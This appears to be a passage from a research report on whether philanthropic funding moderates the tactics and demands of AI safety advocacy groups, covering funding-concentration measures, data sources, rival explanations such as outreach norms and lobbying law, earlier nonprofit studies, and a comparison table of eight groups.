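A demand can be radical one year and ordinary a few years later. Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that, among people worried about extinction from AI, strategies for actively slowing it down had "historically been dismissed and ignored". She was describing her own part of the field, and she noted that people there did discuss some versions of the idea under other names, such as shifting effort from dangerous to safer research. Even she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI down, though her first guess was "probably".

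The Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause came three months later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. In statements that Mowshowitz reproduced, Anthropic supported the letter outright, while OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Mowshowitz also cited an estimate, based on LinkedIn's figures for company size, that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 percent of OpenAI's had signed.

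The wording probably helped. Mowshowitz praised the organizers for talking about "pacing" instead of using older terms like pause or slowdown, and for separating preparation from action. This let people sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory at Google considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. A letter's score therefore describes its text, and a researcher should not assume that every signatory holds the same view. The Decoder also reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the letter. Encode is a grantee of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a study of funding should count the letter among Encode's acts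 even though company employees signed it.

Within two months, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." That statement scores 4 for demand, two points above the letter. In November, he proposed laws that would include speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model from November to January. A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

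Amodei still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". Advocating a slowdown has become respectable faster than advocating a pause, but the demand scale above puts them on the same level. That was a reasonable simplification for 2022, when Grace could treat both as neglected. A study that includes 2026 should record them separately.

One way to allow for the change is to score each demand relative to its date:

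*relative score = the group's score − the median score of a reference set in the same year*

The reference set might be public statements by the largest AI companies. Suppose their median demand rises from 1 in 2022 to 3 in 2026, while an advocacy group asks for binding safety rules, which score 3, in both years. The group's relative score falls from +2 to 0 because its demand stays the same but no longer exceeds the companies'. A critic who says the group "used to be radical" and a director who says it "never changed" can both be right, so a study should report both the absolute and relative scores.

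If the reference set consisted of other AI safety groups, and one funder had softened all of them by a point, every relative score would stay the same and the data wouldn't show the effect. Using AI companies instead avoids this problem because safety funders don't pay for their public statements, but the companies' positions aren't fixed either, and advocates may have helped to change them.

Comparing groups over the same period also cancels out changes that affect them all equally. If a funded group's demands rise by one point between 2022 and 2026 and a similar unfunded group's rise by two, the funded group has moderated by one point relative to the unfunded one. Someone who followed only the funded group would conclude that it had become bolder.

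### Dependence and concentration

Funding dependence is the share of an organization's income that comes from its largest funder. If a group receives $800,000 from one foundation and $100,000 from each of two others, its dependence is 0.8. *Funding concentration* takes account of the other funders too. It is the sum of the squared shares:

0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66

Four equal funders would give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a single funder would give 1. Dividing 1 by the concentration gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same figure, so the group with three funders is about as concentrated as a group with one and a half equal funders.

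Both measures are useful because groups that depend equally on their largest funder can differ in how much they depend on their other funders. One group has two funders who each pay half, so its concentration is 0.5. Another gets half from one foundation and the rest in equal parts from ten small donors, so its concentration is 0.275. Each would lose half its income if its largest funder left. But the first group could also lose half by offending its other funder, while the second could lose only 5 percent by offending any one of its small donors.

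Large grants often cover several years, which can distort measures of a group's dependence on a funder. Suppose a foundation pays a group $3 million in one year for three years of work, and the group raises another $500,000 every year. If researchers count the whole grant in the year it was paid, the foundation provides 86 percent of the group's funding in the first year and none in the next two. If they spread the grant evenly over its term, the share is 67 percent in each year, which better describes who pays the salaries.

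A group with enough savings to last five years can afford to lose a funder, however large that funder's share of its income. PauseAI US, by contrast, warned in November 2024 that it had money only until the end of that year. A study should therefore record how many months each group could survive on its reserves, as well as its dependence and concentration.

### Where the figures come from, and what they leave out

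Coefficient Giving publishes a database of grants, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund announces the results of its rounds. These records list recipients and amounts, but a researcher also needs a recipient's total income to calculate what share of it each grant represents. In the United States, most nonprofits above a small size report their income each year on Form 990, a public tax return. The public copy usually omits donors' names, however, and it can appear a year or more after the money arrived. Private foundations file a different version that lists the grants they paid. A foreign group with no American entity usually files neither.

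Together, these records can set upper and lower bounds on a group's dependence on one funder. Suppose a group's tax return shows $4 million in income, a grant database shows $2.4 million from Good Ventures, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced $400,000. The source of the remaining $1.2 million is unknown. If it came from many small donors, dependence on Good Ventures is 0.6 and concentration is about 0.37. If it all came from Good Ventures through grants missing from the database, dependence is 0.9 and concentration is 0.82. A finding that holds at both ends of this range is much more reliable than one that holds only at a guessed midpoint.

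Some of the unexplained money may have passed through an intermediary. Mowshowitz's *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* has a category for organizations that regrant donations. If a foundation gives one of them $1 million and it passes $200,000 to a campaign group, the group's records may show only the intermediary. The foundation is still the funder if it earmarked the money for the group, but if the intermediary was free to choose the recipient, the intermediary is the funder.

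American charities may do only a limited amount of lobbying, so some set up a sister advocacy organization that can do more, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The sister organization files its own tax return and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. A foundation could pay for research at the charity while someone else pays for lobbying at the sister organization. Scoring the pair as one organization would hide this division, but scoring only the charity would miss the lobbying, so a study should do both.

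Other donors stay private. Mowshowitz, who has been a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund three times, has "generous, essentially unconditional, anonymous support" for his writing. He reports that his benefactors never try to influence his decisions, but outsiders cannot check this because they don't know who the benefactors are. Mowshowitz also expects employees of OpenAI and Anthropic to give much more, some of it through *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity that pays out money on the donor's advice. Public records may therefore show the charity and not the donor. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so this gap in the records may soon become much larger.

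### Recommended by one organization, paid by another

A funder's recommendations are harder to trace than its payments. For most of Open Philanthropy's history, Good Ventures paid nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, and people in the field used "funded by Open Philanthropy" to mean both the recommendation and the payment. Good Ventures later withdrew from some areas, and Open Philanthropy recommended grants in them to other donors, who declined most of its suggestions. Around the end of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, proposed that people stop using the phrase "OP is funding". Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, agreed.

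Counting income by who advised the grant instead of who paid it can change both measures. A group might get 50 percent of its income from Good Ventures, 30 percent from another donor whom Coefficient Giving advises, and 20 percent from an unconnected foundation. Measured by who paid, its dependence on Good Ventures is 0.5 and its concentration is 0.38. Measured by who advised, its dependence on Coefficient is 0.8 and its concentration is 0.68. The group has reason to worry about what Coefficient's staff think of it, because they advise on 80 percent of its income, but only the 50 percent from Good Ventures is directly at stake if Moskovitz and Tuna personally dislike something it does.

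How much this matters depends on Good Ventures' share of the money, which Habryka and Muehlhauser disagreed about. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists and in the past year alone had moved tens of millions of dollars from them to work on global catastrophic risks. Habryka replied that Good Ventures still accounted for at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser answered that this "isn't true," including for his own team, but he gave no percentage.

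Habryka defended his estimate by leaving out grants that a donor would have made anyway. He considered a joint fund to which donors other than Good Ventures contributed about $20 million a year, and gave Open Philanthropy credit for half of that, $10 million. Good Ventures was paying about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. By this count, other donors would need to finance about three such projects every year to reach 5 percent of the total. He admitted that the 50 percent credit was a guess, but full credit would have brought the other donors' share to only about 3 percent.

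His arithmetic is reasonable for Open Philanthropy as a whole, but it doesn't establish the figure for AI safety. Open Philanthropy had given far more to global health and development than to AI, so outside donors could have funded a large share of its AI grants with little effect on the overall percentage. Habryka himself conceded that Good Ventures' share might be substantially lower for AI governance and policy, which includes much of the advocacy that a study of tactics would examine. Researchers should therefore not apply the 95 percent figure to individual AI safety groups. They should record separately who paid for each grant and who advised on it. Where they know only the adviser, they should check whether their results change if they assume Good Ventures paid for all of the grant or none of it.

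## Norms against public outreach and other rival causes

Even good data on funding and tactics cannot by themselves show that funding changed tactics, because AI safety groups had their own reasons to avoid public outreach. The most important was a norm against alarming the public. Open Philanthropy began funding the Future of Life Institute in 2015, so writing from before that year is the best evidence of what people thought before Open Philanthropy's money reached the field.

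### Before the large grants

The early AI safety community did some public outreach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and for years it ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* lists "outreach / education / fundraising" as its second priority for 2011–2012, after research. A small charity has reason to combine outreach and fundraising, since the people who hear about its work are also its most likely donors. A large grant makes outreach less necessary for fundraising, even if the funder has no opinion about tactics.

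Some people around the institute did worry about public audiences. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder, complained that physicists could no longer assess existential risks seriously, because merely asking the question threatened their field's funding. He thought a frank assessment would have to stay secret for fifty years. *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the institute, though its author added in 2014 that the post had relied on a somewhat unrepresentative picture. Another LessWrong post, *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, argued that the institute needed a good reputation for several purposes, including raising money. So donors may have helped shape even a norm that predates the foundation grants.

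MIRI then cut its outreach. According to *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, it made the decision after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. It doubted that further outreach would achieve much, and it thought it could not match the prestige of new efforts at Oxford and Cambridge. MIRI's *2013 in Review* traces the decision to mid-2012, when Singularity University offered to acquire the Summit, and adds that MIRI planned more "indirect outreach" for 2014. MIRI described itself at the time as "somewhat funding limited" in hiring researchers, although it already had some wealthy supporters, such as the investor Peter Thiel.

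MIRI's case is good evidence that a group can retreat from public outreach without pressure from Open Philanthropy. A researcher comparing MIRI's tactics in 2011 and 2017 might attribute the change to grants, when it happened because MIRI sold a conference and others became better placed to do outreach. The case is weaker evidence of a norm against outreach, because MIRI was happy for Oxford and Cambridge to do it.

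Even here, it is hard to rule out that MIRI acted in anticipation of funding. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, interviewed MIRI in February 2011 (GiveWell 2011). The interviewer agreed that unfriendly AI was an existential risk but wondered whether to tell existing donors to keep giving or to stop. MIRI therefore knew, more than a year before the cut, that a possible source of money was paying attention. Its stated reasons don't mention GiveWell, though a group hoping for funding might not have disclosed that motive.

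### The arguments for caution

Three philosophers at Oxford supplied the most formal argument for restraint. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, considered a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an action that affects everyone. Each person estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the true value is −1 and each estimate contains an independent random error from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person then wrongly sees a benefit with a probability of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of *N* people does so is

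*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.16)^*N*

which is about 50 percent for four people and 82 percent for ten. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but the person who most overrates the action decides for everyone. If the true values of possible actions are themselves normally distributed around zero with the same spread, four people do best when each acts only on an estimate above +1.

The paper's examples include geoengineering and the publication of dangerous research. AI advocacy is not among them, but the argument easily applies to it. If ten groups consider a campaign that would turn politicians against AI safety, the group most optimistic about the campaign will probably launch it.

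In the published version of *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg acknowledge a powerful objection to their own argument, that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with the same security clearance. Bostrom and his coauthors answer that lone successes may be more memorable than lone failures, but they accept that more deference would make things worse in a group that already discourages independent action. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* draws on this concession to defend acting alone.

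The curse also applies to vetoes. If a project is worth +1 but any one of ten people can veto it, the chance that at least one does is again 82 percent. A grantmaker that supplies most of a field's money nearly has such a veto. The calculation assumes that people err independently, but groups that read the same forums are likely to make the same mistakes, so the tenth group adds less danger than the calculation implies.

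A different worry is that the public will hear a distorted message. Vaughan (2017), in *The fidelity model of spreading ideas*, explained why the Centre for Effective Altruism had become skeptical of the mass media. The Centre had made a detailed case for taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary, and newspapers reduced it to headlines like "Join Wall Street. Save the world." In a related model by Owen Cotton-Barratt, making people aware of an idea without making them sympathetic to it can win some converts now but reduce the number who might ever accept it. The Centre came to prefer conferences and long conversations. Vaughan was writing about effective altruism in general, two years after Open Philanthropy's first grants to the Future of Life Institute, so although the post documents the norm, it can't establish that the norm came before the money.

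How much distortion matters depends on what the public has to do. Vaughan later noted that some misunderstandings are less harmful than others. *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, by a campaigner who had trained more than 500 activists, broadly supports the model but criticizes how people have understood it. Grace gave a sharper reply in her essay on slowing AI, arguing that obstructing a technology takes far less understanding than building one, and that public dislike has seriously held back genetic engineering even though most people don't know how it works. Her argument is strong for someone who wants everything to slow down, but it doesn't help someone who wants a narrow rule on the most dangerous models and fears getting a bad rule on something else.

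Grace's December 2022 essay is the fullest record of the arguments against even discussing a slowdown. She agreed with another writer that there "seems to have been a quasi-taboo on the topic". *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy* contains a similar recollection that people mostly thought slowing AI was impossible or undesirable, for some good reasons and many that looked poor in hindsight.

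One common reason was the fear of losing a race to a less careful country or company. Grace replied with a game in which two players each decide whether to build advanced AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose 10 units in a catastrophe. If they survive and only one has built, the builder takes 10 units from the other. The average payoffs to a player are:

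| | Other player builds | Other player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −6 | −1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

Each player should copy the other, so mutual restraint is stable if the players can trust each other. But this depends on a high chance of catastrophe. With the same payoffs, if the chance is below 45 percent, building is better whatever the other player does. Grace reported that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the risk of destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. For optimists, she also offered a more complicated model, in which a player facing a 7 percent chance of doom should still put everything into safety, even against an opponent who is racing, partly because the opponent gets half the benefit of the safety work. Grace says she invented the models' numbers, so the models show only that racing isn't obviously right.

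Another reason for avoiding public outreach was the fear of making enemies. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected a push for regulation to fail and to make AI researchers see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". Grace pointed out that many AI researchers are worried too, and argued that "we might get punished" describes the concern more honestly than talk of betraying friends. Grace also argued that people outside the safety community could campaign even if safety researchers couldn't risk it. This seems right, and it makes the old reluctance look more like a rule for insiders than a judgment about whether campaigning would help.

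Nick Beckstead, who worked at Open Philanthropy and later ran the FTX Future Fund, had suggested in 2015 that faster AI progress might reduce the total risk from extreme catastrophes, because advanced AI could help with the risks that don't come from AI. Grace hadn't heard that argument recently. She thanked Beckstead, Luke Muehlhauser and Jaan Tallinn, among many others, for discussion or encouragement, so some people involved in philanthropic funding were at least willing to talk about slowing down AI.

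A commenter on *Richard Ngo's Shortform* argued that quiet work also has risks. Safety researchers might make steady progress but too slowly to prevent a disaster, or they might attract talented people who end up making AI more powerful. Anyone weighing the possible harm from a failed campaign should also consider these risks.

### A norm on both sides of the money

Muehlhauser's career shows why researchers can't easily separate the norm from the funding. He was running MIRI when it reduced its outreach. In 2013 he and Nick Bostrom, one of the philosophers behind the unilateralist's curse, released "Why We Need Friendly AI", which appears in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014). MIRI recorded him discussing strategy with Holden Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-chief executive, in October 2013 and January 2014. *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*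 credits him with strengthening MIRI's ties to effective altruism and creating the conditions for later funding. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance.

As a grantmaker, Muehlhauser has welcomed loud argument from people who expect disaster, but he attributes most concrete progress to people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He prioritized research over outreach long before he became a grantmaker. A grantee who shares his view might have adopted it from MIRI, from the forums they all read, or from seeing which projects he recommends for funding.

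Early norms may influence tactics indirectly, by shaping funding and present-day norms, which may each influence tactics. Early norms may shape funding because funders choose people who think as they do, and present-day norms because people keep their opinions. Funding may also shape present-day norms, because grants pay for the jobs, training and forums through which newcomers learn what is respectable. Funding may influence tactics directly as well, since a funder can refuse to pay for a protest.

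Early norms are therefore a confounder, but today's norms are partly a mediator, so adjusting for them can hide a real effect of funding.

Suppose there are 100 groups, half of them funded. Of the funded groups, 40 now have a cautious norm and 10 an open one. Of the unfunded groups, 20 are cautious and 30 open. In both halves, 10 percent of cautious groups and 60 percent of open groups hold protests:

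| | Cautious groups that protest | Open groups that protest | All groups that protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Unfunded | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Funded groups are 20 points less likely to protest. After adjusting for present-day norms, the difference is zero, and a researcher might announce that funding has no effect. But the true effect depends on when the funded groups became cautious:

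| Cautious funded groups before the grants | Gap today | Gap after adjusting for present-day norms | True average effect on funded groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −20 points | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | −20 points | 0 | −10 points |
| 20 | −20 points | 0 | −20 points |

These figures assume that the unfunded groups' norms never changed and that only the grants changed the funded groups' norms. In the middle row, ten open groups became cautious because of their grants. Six of them would have protested without the grants, but only one does now, so the funding reduced the number of protesting groups by five out of 50. In the bottom row, the funding caused the whole gap, and the adjustment removed all of it.

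Adjusting for present-day norms can also make funding appear to have an effect it doesn't have. Suppose fearless directors keep their groups open to public outreach, while grants make groups cautious. A funded group that is still open to outreach probably has an unusually fearless director, or the grant would have made it cautious. Comparing it with an unfunded group that is also open to outreach then partly compares their directors, and funding can seem to encourage protest.

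To separate the effect of norms from that of funding, researchers could score what each founder wrote about outreach before the group first applied for a grant, using dated forum posts, newsletters and strategy documents like MIRI's. If funded groups became more cautious after receiving grants and unfunded groups with similar early writings didn't, the norm would be part of how funding moderates groups rather than a rival explanation. If both changed alike, something else probably changed them. However, unfunded groups attend the same conferences and read the same forums, some of which the donors pay for. If grants made the whole community more cautious, this comparison would underestimate their effect.

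### Limits on lobbying

American charities also have a legal reason to be careful. A charity can lose its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of its work. Because "substantial" is vague, the law lets most public charities choose a formula instead. They may spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 of their charitable spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next, and 5 percent of the rest, with a ceiling of $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $2 million, the limit is

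$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + $25,000 = $250,000

and no more than a quarter of that, $62,500, can go toward urging the public to contact lawmakers. In 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team said that its charity status limited its work in Washington.

The law can explain why a group does little lobbying, but not why it avoids protests outside AI companies or is reluctant to mention extinction. Protests and public statements count as lobbying only if they promote a position on specific legislation. The formula for the lobbying limit is also the same whoever the donors are. Charities report their lobbying expenses on their tax returns, so researchers can check how close a group comes to its limit. If a group spends $20,000 out of a possible $250,000, the limit doesn't explain why it lobbies so little. If that group starts lobbying heavily once small donors replace its foundation, with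 its legal status unchanged, channeling becomes a more likely explanation.

Some of the law's effect does come through funding. Private foundations are taxed on grants they earmark for lobbying, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies. A group that replaces small donations with restricted foundation grants may therefore lobby less, which would be an effect of foundation funding even if nobody at the foundation wanted it.

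### Party politics

Many people in AI safety fear that the issue will become partisan. An Open Philanthropy employee, writing in a personal capacity, said it was valuable for AI safety to remain "somewhat bipartisan" and that advocates should generally try not to make enemies. The employee liked a protest where activists gave Meta staff copies of a research paper, but worried that calls for a pause might backfire with the experts whom policymakers trust.

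A group that fears partisanship should avoid rallies with one party's politicians but still be willing to make strong demands alongside both parties. Coders can test this by recording whether each act favors a party. If a group also turns down a protest with speakers from both parties, it must have another reason. The fear should also be strongest around elections, and as common among groups with no large funder as among groups with one.

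Here too, the funder may be part of the cause. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that his team found other donors for such work and that good opportunities were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka thought the policy gave founders a large incentive to avoid working with the political right. If he is correct, the funding has changed the field's politics but has not necessarily moderated its tactics, since conservative and progressive groups can both hold polite briefings or block roads.

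### The Politico report

In October 2023 a news story gave groups another reason to avoid public attention. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Critics told Politico that the network might distract Congress from present harms such as bias, and that licenses for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors.

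Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies most. But Politico found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

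The critics feared that the money had made Washington more alarmed, through tactics few people could see, which is almost the reverse of channeling. Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, told other policy groups that he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers. He asked the groups to keep it off the public internet because, according to RAND, it was not yet final. On the scales for tactics, this scores 1 for form, the mildest, and 3 for demand, because the proposal called for binding rules.

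Coverage like this could make groups quieter directly, if they want to avoid similar stories about themselves, or indirectly, by influencing their donors. After the Center for AI Policy ran short of money, someone who works in government relations suggested that such stories had made federal advocacy riskier for prominent donors, but did not know whether they had influenced any. If donors withdrew because of the coverage and groups moderated their tactics to win them back, that would be channeling, set off by the press.

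A study could separate the effects of publicity and funding by comparing Open Philanthropy grantees that the article named with similar grantees that it didn't, before and after October 2023. If only the named groups became quieter while everyone's funding stayed the same, publicity is the more likely cause. If the unnamed grantees also became quieter, and similar groups without large donors did not, the shared funder becomes a more likely cause, although the unnamed grantees might have feared being named next.

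### Jobs at AI companies, and friends there

AI safety groups may be less confrontational toward AI companies because they want to work with them. In *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (August 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world where oil companies and environmentalists go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might become a coal baron. He thought AI safety was like this. Two of its biggest teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies doing the most to advance AI. As Grace summarized his argument, those friendships were valuable because they encouraged the companies to take safety seriously.

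Grace wrote that if the usual argument for AI risk is right, the good intentions of whoever turns on a dangerous system make little difference, though she would "still pay a lot to be in the room to try". One critic of AI safety lobbying complained that people stay quiet to get into the right rooms and then find that nobody listens when they speak. AI Impacts, in a reply to Alexander, gave a friendlier explanation for the closeness between safety advocates and AI companies, which is that both hope AI will help build a technological utopia. On that account, someone might go easy on the companies out of conviction, without thinking about a job.

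Access is hard to separate from funding because the same people can offer both. When Politico's article appeared, Muehlhauser was one of Anthropic's four board members, though Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. A grantee who attacked Anthropic might have worried about a grant, a job and a friendship at once.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it also employs many safety researchers but lacks Anthropic's ties to Open Philanthropy. Groups that want access should be gentle with both companies, while groups that mainly want to please the funder should be gentler with Anthropic. Researchers would have to compare reactions to similar conduct, since one company may deserve more criticism. They could also look for groups that lost access to a company's models but kept their grants. If those groups became more outspoken, they had probably been holding back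 criticism to keep their access.

### Honest disagreement

People may use mild language because their beliefs are mild. Yudkowsky contrasts his own message, "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies," with a softer one he associates with effective altruists, that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance of everyone dying is worryingly high. He thinks people choose the softer wording in large part because they can say it "in polite company".

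Muehlhauser replied, speaking for himself, that the difference had less to do with social pressure than with how confident anyone can be about technologies that don't yet exist. Since 2010, he had believed, based on his own reasoning, that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He became more agnostic when he gave weight to other people's judgment and the record of similar predictions, and his overall view had not consistently been above "probably".

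His reply is plausible, and it also shows why wording is poor evidence of motive. Muehlhauser's personal reasoning would score about 5 for language, the same as Yudkowsky's slogan, while his overall view would often score 4. Both are sincere, and a person with two sincere answers can give the milder one to a nervous audience without lying or even noticing the choice. Such considerations can influence Yudkowsky too. Grace cites him for the worry that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading labs.

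Beliefs can clearly change tactics. MIRI gave up much of its outreach in 2013, but by 2024 it had returned to it, moving from mainly technical research toward policy and public communication. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* welcomed the shift because technical work seemed very unlikely to succeed in time, which left slowing AI down as the alternative.

An anonymous survey could help separate belief from pressure. Researchers would ask staff for their personal and overall estimates of the chance of extinction, then compare these with what their organizations say in public. If the private and public versions match, Muehlhauser's explanation is the better one. If staff are more alarmed in private by about the same amount whoever pays them, Yudkowsky is probably right about polite company. Channeling predicts that the difference will be larger at groups that depend on one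 cautious funder and will shrink after they find other money. A single survey would not detect the effect on people whose beliefs the funding had already changed, so researchers would need to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before their first grant.

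## Comparing groups with different funders

The most direct way to look for moderation is to compare the tactics of groups with different funders. Sociologists have done this for the environmental movement and for American nonprofits in general, and their results show that the conclusion depends heavily on whether a researcher observes each group once or several times.

### Which environmental groups got grants

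For *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, J. Craig Jenkins, Jason Carmichael, Robert Brulle and Heather Boughton matched foundation grants to environmental groups from 1961 to 2000 with an inventory of the groups that existed in those years. The inventory let them identify groups that received no grants, which a list of grants would omit. They found that foundations preferred groups that avoided protest, but also older groups, groups on the northeastern seaboard, and groups with a conservative, mainstream view of environmental problems. More than half of the grants went to the top 20 recipients, while groups with alternative outlooks, such as environmental justice, received a little over 5 percent in 2000.

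These findings describe who got the money. The preference for the Northeast is almost certainly selection, because few groups would move to another region to win a grant. The preference for groups that avoided protest is probably selection too, but anticipation may have contributed, since a group can give up protest much more easily than it can move. To detect transformation, a researcher would need to know how often each group protested before and after it sought its first grant.

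### Government money and lobbying

Government grants raise the same worry as foundation grants, that nonprofits will avoid opposing their funders. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz (2004), in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?*, also gave reasons to expect the opposite. A nonprofit that depends on public money has an incentive to lobby for more of it, and an agency that relies on a nonprofit to deliver services can't easily punish it for speaking out. They wanted to find out which effects are stronger.

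Their first data set was a 1998 survey of leaders at 1,236 American religious congregations. About 3 percent of congregations received government money for social services. Of those, 59 percent had taken part in at least one of eight political activities, such as registering voters, lobbying or organizing a march, compared with 41 percent of the others. Outward-looking congregations might be more likely both to seek grants and to enter politics, so the researchers adjusted for general community involvement, along with size, theology, race, education and other traits. Congregations with government money were still more likely to do each of the eight activities, and the difference was statistically significant for four. Their odds of organizing a demonstration or march were about three and a half times as high.

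The second data set covers nonprofits in Minneapolis and St. Paul. Researchers interviewed the heads of 229 organizations in 1980 and went back four times, the last in 1994. Among organizations that had government money in 1980, 35 percent lobbied over the next four years, compared with 13 percent of those without it. Chaves and colleagues ran 12 statistical models, using three measures of government funding in each of four periods. Funding predicted significantly more lobbying in three models and had no significant effect in the other nine.

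Following the same organizations over time lets a researcher compare each one with its own past. Suppose 40 of 100 funded groups and 20 of 100 unfunded groups lobbied in 1984, and 30 and 20 did in 1988. A researcher who surveyed them only in 1988 would find more lobbying among the funded groups and might conclude that government money encourages it. With the 1984 figures, the researcher would also see that lobbying had fallen by ten percentage points among the funded groups and had not changed among the rest.

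Chaves and colleagues guarded against this mistake by adjusting for whether each organization had lobbied in the previous period. They couldn't do so for the earliest period, which produced two of their three significant increases, because nobody had asked about lobbying in 1980. With the adjustment, only one model in nine shows a clear increase. Public relations efforts aimed at politicians and agencies rose with the amount of government money, even after a similar adjustment. The cautious conclusion, which they also offer, is that government funding did not suppress political activity.

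They also checked for reverse causation, since lobbying might bring in government money. They found signs of this in five of 24 models, signs of the opposite in one, and no clear effect in the rest.

These results are reassuring about government grants, but they don't carry over easily to AI safety. A homeless shelter can lobby a legislature for a bigger shelter budget, whereas an AI safety group can't increase its Good Ventures grant by lobbying Congress. AI safety groups therefore lack one of the main reasons that publicly funded nonprofits became politically active. Also, few organizations in either data set depended heavily on government money. Only seven congregations got more than a tenth of their income from government, and 15 to 20 percent of the Minneapolis and St. Paul organizations got more than two-thirds.

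More seriously, the researchers recorded whether a nonprofit lobbied but not what it asked for. An AI safety group that went from demanding a ban to requesting voluntary standards would count as lobbying in both years. Also, only 156 of the 229 organizations remained in the study by 1994, and those that dropped out were mostly small or new, as many AI safety groups are. A group that closes because a funder leaves disappears from this kind of data, even though its closure may be the funder's largest effect.

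### Eight AI safety groups

The table below compares eight groups that try to influence AI policy. It leaves out research organizations such as Redwood because researchers seldom make demands, and including them would make Coefficient Giving's grantees look mild for that reason alone. The numbers in parentheses are rough scores for each group's most characteristic work on the five-point scales for form and demand. Another coder might score several groups a point higher or lower.

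| Group | Known sources of income | Main tactics | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI US | Future of Life Institute ($200,000, published in 2026), individual donors | Protests and volunteer lobbying (4) | Pause the most advanced AI (4) |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation | Open letters, lobbying, grants to others (3) | Pause training of the most powerful models (4) |
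| ControlAI | Unclear | Public campaigns, briefings for lawmakers (3) | Ban superintelligence (5) |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.6 million in 2025) | Research, talks, public communication (2) | Halt the development of superintelligence (5) |
| Encode | Survival and Flourishing Fund ($516,000 in 2025), FLI | Campaigns for bills, open letters (3) | Binding safety laws (3) |
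| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Lobbying (1) | Security rules for AI chips, such as location checks (3) |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) | Large grants recommended by Open Philanthropy | Lobbying, policy research (1) | Voluntary standards and public research funding (1) |
| Center for AI Policy, closed in 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, individual donors | Lobbying, congressional briefings (1) | Mandatory audits of advanced AI (3) |

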